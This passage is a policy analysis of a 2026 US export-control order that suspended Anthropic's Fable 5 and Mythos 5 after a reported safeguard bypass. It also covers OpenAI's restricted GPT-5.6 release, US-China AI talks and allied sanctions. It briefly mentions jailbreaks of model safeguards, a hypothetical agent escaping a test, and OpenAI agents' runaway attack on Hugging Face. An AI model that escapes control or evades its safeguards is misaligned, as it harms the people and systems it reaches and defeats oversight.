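On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American institutions, among them major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the order until Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, but was still working with the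 government on access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that the withdrawal letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

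### The government's reasons

Lutnick's first letter cited legal powers but did not explain the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave an early account of the government's reasons, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He considered the bypass serious enough to make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon.

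Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model.

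When members asked whether BIS had made that evaluation, Kessler said another part of the department was responsible for it and cited CAISI. He did not say what CAISI had found about Fable 5. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but BIS did not need their approval for this kind of letter.

Officials were separately worried about who was getting Mythos. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration had reviewed a list of 111 organisations with early access and had considered export controls because some seemed to have links to China. One was the South Korean carrier SK Telecom. The White House had SK Telecom's access revoked days before the June order, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*,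 which cites *Wired*.

The most serious allegation, from unnamed sources who spoke to Semafor, is that a China-linked group had already used the bypass. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) notes that the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

None of these reasons explains the whole order. The bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, so it offered little to Glasswing partners who already had Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards. Suspicion of a partner's links to China could justify controls on Mythos 5, but the government had already dealt with SK Telecom individually. Neither concern is a good reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders in friendly countries.

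### What the NSA tests found

At a Senate hearing on 11 June, the day before the order, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports a more limited account that an American official later gave the Associated Press. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure government systems and that it had identified some vulnerabilities within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

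Finding a vulnerability is much easier than exploiting it and getting past a system's other defenses, so the official's account does not support Warner's wording. The account still shows that the underlying model was valuable to an attacker. But the tests used Mythos, and the government said it was worried about how much of that ability the reported bypass had unlocked in Fable 5.

### Anthropic's reply

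Anthropic argued that the bypass had unlocked almost nothing new. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the order, the company said that the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It added that if every developer had to withdraw a model over such a narrow flaw, nearly all new releases would stop.

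Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

The Kimi K2.7 result matters most for judging uplift, because if a Chinese model could do the same work, Chinese hackers would have gained very little from this bypass. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly wanted its product back. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives supported the company's general point in a letter to the government, calling the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of them could make that comparison because they regularly used competing models, but they also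 wanted a useful tool restored.

The government's best answer is that one bypass may be a sign of others. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. A hostile state that found one first could use much of Mythos's hacking ability through an ordinary Fable account. Anthropic replied that testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak without success, and that it kept customers' data for 30 days to help detect and stop attacks.

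Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the body Kessler cited as the government's assessor thought highly of safeguards that the order treated as inadequate. But this is the company's summary of CAISI's opinion, and it doesn't show what CAISI had told Lutnick by 12 June.

Anthropic improved the safeguards during the shutdown by adding a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government can fairly count the filter as a benefit of the order, though Anthropic might have built it without a worldwide shutdown.

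### How an is-informed letter works

BIS usually controls exports through a public list. Exporters use an item's classification number to look up whether they need a licence to send it to a given country. BIS can also bypass the list by privately sending a single company an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement for a named item or transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. BIS had previously used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling certain chips to China.

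Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

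Mayer Brown thinks the public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gives that fear some factual basis. But the firm knows of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries' spies to require a licence for every foreign person.

The order applied to people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports, which treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Under this rule, a company in San Francisco that lets a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa study controlled source code has exported the code to Canada. A Canadian with a green card is exempt because the rule doesn't count U.S. permanent residents as foreign nationals.

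Previous administrations were wary of applying this rule to new technologies. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted such technologies because of the effect the rule would have on American businesses.

### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

If a designer in Lyon asks Fable 5 to repair a web page, the designer receives the corrected code, but the weights stay in the data centre. The government has to identify something Anthropic exported in order to require a licence.

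The weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, but the designer doesn't receive them. A rule covering only weights would affect foreign employees who work with them directly, but not ordinary customers.

The models' answers do cross the border, and Rozenshtein suggests that some could count as technology because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. Working attack code might qualify, but a repaired web page would not. Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not name any type of answer or any item that the answers would help someone build.

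Commerce could argue that giving a user access to the running model releases the technology, because the user can distil the model by asking it enough questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unpersuasive. BIS stated in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation should not make every conversation an export of the model.

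BIS also issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of cloud software as not an export. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. Critics of the order infer from this that BIS lacks that power now. The bill is some evidence for their view but does not prove it, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

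A weaker argument against the order is that the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defence for Anthropic, but the company would find it hard to maintain that it has already distributed the model widely while also making its better argument, that customers never receive a copy.

Judging by the published arguments, Commerce has a good claim to control foreign employees' access to weights but a poor one to control ordinary hosted use, though no court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order vacated, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls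 in Law360* records that Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored foreign access. BIS could therefore send another such letter with no court ruling against the first.

### Allies, employees and customers

Project Glasswing had already made foreign institutions dependent on American decisions. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that 200 institutions in 15 countries had used Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities. Losing Mythos 5 directly weakened these institutions, which were meant to get a head start over attackers.

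The order was especially awkward for Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. British users lost the model three days after it came out. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) states that Britain and the European Union sought exemptions, and cites reports that Washington would not grant Britain's request. When the US government partly relented on 26 June, American institutions were given access first.

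The order gave European politicians of very different views the same argument for building their own AI. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) names Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands among those who called for AI sovereignty. An adversary can exploit European distrust of Washington even without an Anthropic account. Washington needs European help to find proxy networks and enforce chip controls, and governments that fear the next order may apply to them will be less willing to help.

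The order restricted the work of foreign employees at American AI companies because of their nationality. It covered some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards, and Lutnick waited two weeks before exempting them. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, who predicted that many Chinese-born researchers would return to China. He was guessing within hours of the order, but even a few departures could give Chinese developers know-how that lasts longer than access to one model.

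Software that customers depended on stopped working on a Friday evening. Legion complained that it had built its platform around Fable 5. Spencer Fane now advises companies to write contracts that cover a sudden government-ordered shutdown and check that they can switch to another model. The advice is sensible, and following it makes a company less dependent on any American provider.

Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. That data might let it keep a model available to Americans during another such order. But it would have to collect and protect identity data from a very large number of people, and a state's hackers could still gain access with a stolen American identity.

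### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

The government handled OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, differently. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to limit the model to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

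OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that the company gave officials the names of proposed customers and received feedback. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July.

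| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| How it acted | Order backed by penalties | Request |
| Who could use the model at first | Nobody outside the government's exemptions, and in practice no customers for two weeks | About 20 approved companies |
| Time until general access | 19 days after the shutdown | 13 days after the preview began |

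The approach to GPT-5.6 had clear advantages. Nobody lost a tool they were already using, and the approved companies could work with the model while CAISI tested it. Selecting customers by name also avoided having to check millions of people's passports. The main drawback was that almost every defender in the world, including those in allied countries, had to wait. For that reason, OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* to making this kind of government access process the long-term default.

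It is hard to know how freely OpenAI agreed. A White House official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. But OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after Commerce shut down its main competitor's best models. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's dissemination if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. His statement is good evidence that officials see export controls as a way to enforce a framework they call voluntary.

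### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress asked for the government's evidence while the models were still offline. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether models from other developers, including open-weight ones, had the same dangerous ability as Anthropic's, and whether Commerce had tested all these models by the same standard. They also asked who had conducted the evaluations and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies.

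Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August, including Lutnick and the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio. One of the five was Warner, who had described the NSA tests in such alarming terms. The letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), accepts that the administration may have had real security concerns but criticises its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach". The senators' nine questions included:

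- what standards and legal powers the administration uses to restrict a model, including for foreign nationals inside the United States
- how it tells an isolated bypass from an ability that creates an unacceptable risk
- how a company can challenge a decision or have it reconsidered
- how officials will avoid cutting off allies, operators of critical infrastructure and foreign employees who pose no threat
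- whether the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI could push customers towards Chinese models

The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days of receiving the letter, or by early September. They allowed a classified annex so that officials could disclose the standards they had applied while protecting intelligence about a Chinese group.

On the last question, the senators noted that the stock price of a Chinese developer on the Commerce Department's Entity List roughly doubled after the June order. A share price reflects investors' expectations, so the increase doesn't show how many customers switched. Officials could get better evidence by asking American cloud companies how much their customers' use of Chinese models rose between 12 June and 1 July.

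### Weighing uplift against cost

Nothing public shows that officials compared what adversaries would have gained from the two models with what everyone else would lose under the order. Lutnick may still have acted on good classified evidence.

Limiting the order to citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea might not have reduced the damage much. Anthropic would still have had to find every Chinese citizen among its users in California, and it had no way to do so that evening. The problem was using nationality as the test, as well as the number of nationalities covered. A provider can act much faster on what it already monitors, such as an account's location, its owner and the kind of work it requests.

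Officials could, for example, have asked Anthropic to send any request related to computer security to the weaker Opus 4.8 until the company had improved Fable 5's filter. Anthropic already uses Opus 4.8 for requests that the filter blocks. This option would still have relied on the filter to recognise security requests, and the reported bypass had just shown that the filter could fail. Officials who thought the risk too high could have suspended Fable 5 alone and let the vetted defenders keep using Mythos 5.

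As a rough calculation with invented figures, suppose the full shutdown cost Anthropic and its customers $10 million a day, or $180 million over the 18 days the controls lasted. Suppose also that a hostile state with a universal jailbreak could do $10 billion more damage than it could with free models. The shutdown would be worth its cost if it cut the chance of that extra damage by at least 1.8 percentage points.

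If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass Amazon reported did not come close to giving a hostile state that much uplift. The order would then need to have stopped someone from finding a much worse bypass, either during those 18 days or afterwards through the stronger filter. If a China-linked group was using the reported bypass and had begun to extend it, a reduction of 1.8 points is easy to believe. The case for the order therefore depends heavily on evidence about that group, which the government has not made public.

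## Negotiating with China: the 2015 cyber agreement and the AI talks since 2024

The June 2026 order restricted what an American company could supply. The US government cannot give such orders to a Chinese developer that publishes a dangerous model, or to a Chinese intelligence service that wants Claude's weights. It has to persuade the Chinese government to restrain them. The closest precedent is a promise about hacking that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in 2015.

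### The 2015 pledge on trade secrets

On 25 September 2015, the two presidents announced in Washington that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets and other confidential business information for the benefit of its companies. They also promised to help with each other's cybercrime investigations. Ministers would meet twice a year to review progress, and officials would use a hotline to deal with stalled requests.

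The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. That summer, the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Stealing those records for intelligence would not have broken the pledge. Chinese state hackers would likewise break it if they stole Claude's weights for a company to sell, but not if they stole them for the army. Distillation by a private company would not break it either unless the Chinese government knowingly supported it, and American agencies have claimed only that the government was "likely" aware.

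Xi made the promise under pressure. In May 2014, the Justice Department had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015, Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of foreigners who profited from stolen trade secrets. At the end of August, a few weeks before Xi's state visit, the *Washington Post* reported that officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. Xi sent his domestic security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of talks before the visit.

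The security company FireEye published the best-known data on what happened next in *Redline Drawn* (June 2016). It tracked break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. The monthly number fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye linked it to Xi's military and political reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American government action. The company could count only the break-ins it detected, so the number would also have fallen if the hackers had become better at hiding.

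Some theft continued after the pledge. FireEye found 13 of the groups still breaking into corporate networks in America, Europe and Japan. In 2017, American prosecutors charged three men connected to a Chinese security company, Boyusec, and accused one of them of taking files from Trimble, a maker of satellite navigation equipment, starting about three months after the pledge. Prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering it. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was well outside the terms of the agreement. The next month, prosecutors charged two hackers whom they linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

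The United States obtained the pledge because it had a credible threat of sanctions and a deadline, and asked for something narrow. Xi may also have wanted to stop army hackers from working for private clients. But the pledge set no standard of proof and no penalty, and the hacking could move from army units to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors. The threat also faded. Obama never imposed the sanctions, and after President Trump began a broad trade war in 2018, China had less to gain from keeping this one promise. The pledge probably helped extend an existing decline in hacking for perhaps a year or two. This modest success depended on American companies being able to detect the break-ins.

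### The AI talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to be planning otherwise, so the statement required little of them, and it included no way to check compliance. But it showed that they could agree to limit one use of AI while disagreeing about chips.

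When Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, tariffs and export controls dominated the discussion, although the Chinese account named AI as a possible area of cooperation. At their meeting in Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to start government talks on AI, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Those talks took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

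That is an important change from Geneva, where diplomats and technology officials led the talks. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai supports the use of trade teams because they meet often and know each other, and predicts that the dialogue will lean towards export controls and the governance of models. But the arrangement should worry anyone who wants to keep security controls out of a tariff deal, because the officials who negotiate over soybeans now also negotiate over AI. The new Board of Trade, which handles tariff reductions, does appear to exclude AI and export controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

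During Xi's visit to Washington later in September, the governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

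After meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped to use the dialogue to discuss protocols for runaway AI agents and for non-state actors, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

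Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, and that a human must be involved in launching any major military operation (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

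The incident channel is also still vague. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where trade is likely to take time away from AI. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

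### What China says it wants

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral restrictions to disrupt the supply of AI, and said every country has an equal right to develop the technology. It also called for joint work to keep terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI. A Chinese action plan published in July 2025 added support for open-source development, risk testing and sharing information about threats.

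These aims suit China's interests, since its companies publish the best open-weight models and need foreign chips. They also conflict with each other, because terrorists can download open-weight models too. A Chinese national standards committee acknowledged this risk in a September 2025 safety framework, which warned that AI could help extremists acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

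China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, but its foreign ministry has also called direct talks with the United States an important path (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

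China answers American accusations with denials and accusations of its own. It has called the distillation claims groundless, and in October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time. It also accuses the United States of hypocrisy. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) argued that Washington was calling for cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. Four days later, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again, including on overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

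The editorial overstates the contradiction. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on missiles without selling each other missile technology. But the complaint shows what China would ask for in return for any major concession.

### Private protest

A private complaint is the easiest option. American officials could give their Chinese counterparts the addresses of a proxy network that is attacking an AI developer and ask them to shut it down. China could do so without admitting anything. Since China would have promised nothing, the United States could judge the result only by whether the attacks continued.

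Raising hacking directly with Chinese officials has had mixed results. Obama raised commercial hacking with Xi in California in June 2013, but the fall in intrusions recorded by FireEye began only a year later, around the time of the army officers' indictment. A December 2024 meeting in Geneva was more informative. American officials raised the Volt Typhoon intrusions, in which hackers had hidden in the networks of American ports, water utilities and other infrastructure. According to an April 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report, the Chinese side indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, although China publicly denied responsibility.

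Protest fails when ignoring it has no consequences. It can also backfire, because evidence specific enough to be convincing may reveal how American intelligence obtained it.

### An incident hotline

If an AI agent escaped from a test at a Chinese company and shut down a hospital's computers in Ohio, a quick warning from Beijing would help the hospital recover and make Washington less likely to mistake the accident for an attack. Warnings from Washington would give China the same protection from American accidents. Such accidents are a real possibility, as Bessent acknowledged when he blamed OpenAI's management for its agents' runaway attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

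If China failed to warn the United States, American investigators might later trace the agent and find that its developer had known about the incident for days, but they could not easily prove that the Chinese government had known. The developer will usually find out first, so the channel depends on each government requiring its own companies to report serious incidents quickly.

A hotline also fails if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular unannounced tests would show whether officials with enough authority were on duty. A government could use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so each alert should include technical details that the other side can check, such as the addresses the agent used.

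The hotline is the easiest option to justify because neither government would have to reveal how its best models work or give up an advantage, although it would do nothing about deliberate misuse.

### Notice of dangerous capabilities

The governments could also warn each other before a company releases a model with a specified dangerous ability, such as building complete exploits without human help. If China had notified the United States while Zhipu was still limiting GLM-5.3 to selected partners, American software companies would have had more time to prepare. China would want the same notice of models like Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software that Chinese banks and hospitals use.

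Breaches would be easy to notice for open-weight models, because CAISI could download a model on the day of its release, test it and compare the result with any notice China had given. If a company used a closed model only internally, the other government might never find out about a breach.

The main obstacle is deciding what triggers a notice. The NSA's benchmark is classified, and China has no reason to accept a threshold it can't see. A notice would also reveal to foreign spies which unreleased model was worth stealing. Beginning with models whose weights a company is about to publish would be safer, because those weights would soon be public.

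Exchanging test methods, as Bessent proposed, would be a useful first step. Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) suggests that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both required a test for the same few abilities, a notice could simply report the result. Sharing the methods requires some care, since people could learn hacking or virus design from a detailed test of those skills.

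### Keeping AI-run attacks off critical infrastructure

Both countries would gain from promising not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, hospitals or water supplies. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI would not rule out such attacks. It requires human involvement, and an attack on a power station would meet that requirement if it were run like the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, in which people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

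A promise that covered only AI-run attacks would also be hard to check. The victim might see thousands of requests arriving faster than a person could type, but ordinary automated software can send those too. If the attacker ran a downloaded model, no AI provider would have a record of it. A ban on disrupting certain targets by any method would be much easier to apply, because a power company, for example, would know it had an outage. Investigators would still have to identify the attacker.

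Volt Typhoon shows why even that might fail. Armies gain access to infrastructure in peacetime so that they can disrupt it during a conflict, and neither side is likely to give up an option it thinks it may need in a war over Taiwan. A promise not to disrupt infrastructure in peacetime is more realistic, but it would leave the hidden access in place, so American utilities would still need to find and remove it.

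### Criminals and terrorists

Neither government wants a terrorist group to get help with a biological weapon, and both have said so. They could require providers of hosted models to block the most dangerous biology requests. The two governments could also share warnings about criminals who move between American and Chinese services. Investigators could check compliance by posing as customers and sending each service the same test requests.

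Open weights are the difficult part of negotiating with China. Moonshot's weakening of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that a Chinese developer can hold back an ability. American testers could check whether other companies had done the same, and whether users could easily restore what was missing. But China promotes open models as a benefit to poorer countries, and the United States would have trouble asking for a limit that it refuses to impose at home, where the White House's review framework excludes open models.

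Sharing information about users is riskier. Chinese officials have used AI to monitor dissidents abroad, and China might describe a Uyghur activist as a terrorist to get account data. The governments could avoid this by sharing attack methods and malware, but not users' names or conversations. With that restriction, cooperation against a small group of shared enemies looks worthwhile, even if it covers only hosted models at first.

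### Easing controls in exchange for commitments

China would gain most from access to better chips or models, so the United States could ask for the most in return for that access, such as an end to state-backed theft of model weights. This leverage may be smaller than it looks. Bessent says that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, and that Chinese companies have ordered few of them while they develop their own. Chinese commentators argue that more restrictions will only speed up self-sufficiency (Asia Times, 2026). China would probably want the chips that the United States is least willing to sell.

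The exchange would also favor China, because China can break its promise at any time but the United States can't take back chips it has delivered. Suppose, with invented figures, that American companies deliver 10,000 advanced chips a month in return for a promise not to steal weights. China breaks the promise after four months, and the United States takes another three to find out. By then China has 70,000 chips, including 30,000 delivered after the breach. Smaller shipments would reduce the loss, but some state hacking campaigns have stayed hidden for much longer than three months.

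The bargain would be sounder if the United States could check within days whether China had kept its side. That would be possible if China agreed to give notice before publishing a dangerous open-weight model, but not if it agreed not to steal weights.

### Whether to bargain over access

The best argument for talking to China is that denying access to American models can't solve the problem. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, and most of them are Chinese. The Chinese government can make Zhipu delay a release, which no American export rule can do. Talks also take little effort compared with the harm a misunderstanding between two nuclear powers could do. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), written after the May summit, predicts little change in the underlying competition but describes future meetings as a way to test commitments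 and limit risks.

Opponents of bargaining over access worry that China will use the talks to delay controls and offer promises that nobody can check. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) concluded that China was trying to buy time and forestall new export controls. If restrictions become negotiable, China also has a reason to create problems that it can later offer to stop. Companies and allies that gave up sales to enforce the controls would be less willing to do so again.

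The 2015 agreement supports both arguments. The United States obtained China's promise by threatening new sanctions rather than by removing existing controls, and China's adherence weakened as the threat faded. This supports attaching a specific penalty to each future commitment, but is a poor reason for offering advanced chips in exchange for one.

Hosted access would be less dangerous to offer than chips or weights, because a provider can withdraw it. The United States might, for example, let identified Chinese hospitals use an American model in return for China giving notice of dangerous open-weight releases, and cut them off if China failed to do so. The offer would still not be fully reversible, because a Chinese developer could use a hospital's account to distill the model before the provider closed it.

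## Acting with allies and through the United Nations

A promise from China would not stop a Russian hacking unit from renting accounts through a reseller in Bangkok. The United States would need the Thai authorities to close down the reseller. It also needs other governments to help make an accusation against Russia credible and to agree on what conduct justifies an accusation.

### Joint attribution and sanctions

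Often no single government has all the evidence about an AI-aided attack. In the Russian campaign against makers of drone parts, an American company had the hackers' requests to its model, while the victims, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, had the traces of the break-ins. Investigators with both sets of records could check whether malware the hackers had requested later turned up in a ministry's network. Russia would also find it harder to dismiss an accusation from several governments as American propaganda if each had examined the evidence before signing it.

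Evidence that an attacker used AI does little to identify the attacker. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the speed and nature of a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it, but he did not name a culprit (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

WannaCry, which predates the current generation of AI, is a well-documented example of joint attribution. In May 2017, this malicious software spread around the world, encrypting computers and demanding payment to unlock them. English hospitals had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The FBI traced the software to North Korean hackers, including Park Jin Hyok, a programmer who had worked in China for the front company Chosun Expo. The FBI's investigation, which also covered earlier attacks on Sony Pictures and Bangladesh's central bank, required about 85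 formal requests to foreign countries for evidence.

| Step | Date | Time after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The United States blames North Korea, joined by Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan | December 2017 | 7 months |
| The United States charges Park and imposes sanctions on Park and Chosun Expo | September 2018 | 16 months |
| The European Union imposes sanctions on Chosun Expo | July 2020 | 38 months |

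Park remained out of reach, and the hacking continued. In March 2022, North Korean hackers stole about $620 million from Ronin, a network that players of an online game used to move cryptocurrency. In January 2025, the United States, Japan and South Korea jointly blamed North Korea for another series of thefts. Less than six weeks later, its hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

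North Korea is hard to deter with sanctions because it was already under heavy ones and had little more to lose. The penalties probably matter more to businesses. A bank or cryptocurrency exchange that wants to operate in America or Europe has a strong reason to avoid sanctioned customers. Similarly, sanctions on an AI reseller may achieve more than sanctions on the hacking unit it serves, because the reseller needs banks, servers and paying customers.

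The delay is a bigger problem for AI than it was for WannaCry. At the rate Lyptus Research measured, the best models would be able to complete hacking tasks about 100 times as long after 38 months. European sanctions are slow partly because every member government must agree. Allies could save time by deciding in advance which records to request from AI companies, how to share them and how confident they must be before making an accusation. The State Department could then use the same standard of confidence in the assessments that H.R. 7058 would require.

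### Closing resale routes

Allies can also act against servers and companies in their own territory. In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian company that had rented servers to users of the LockBit ransomware. Within days, Dutch police took 127 of its servers in Amsterdam offline.

A network that resells access to American models has similar weak points, such as rented servers, payment accounts and perhaps a registered company. Local police can inspect these if they have a legal basis. A legal basis is easy to find when the reseller uses stolen payment cards, but selling access to Claude against Anthropic's terms may be only a breach of contract. Some governments would have to change their laws before they could help.

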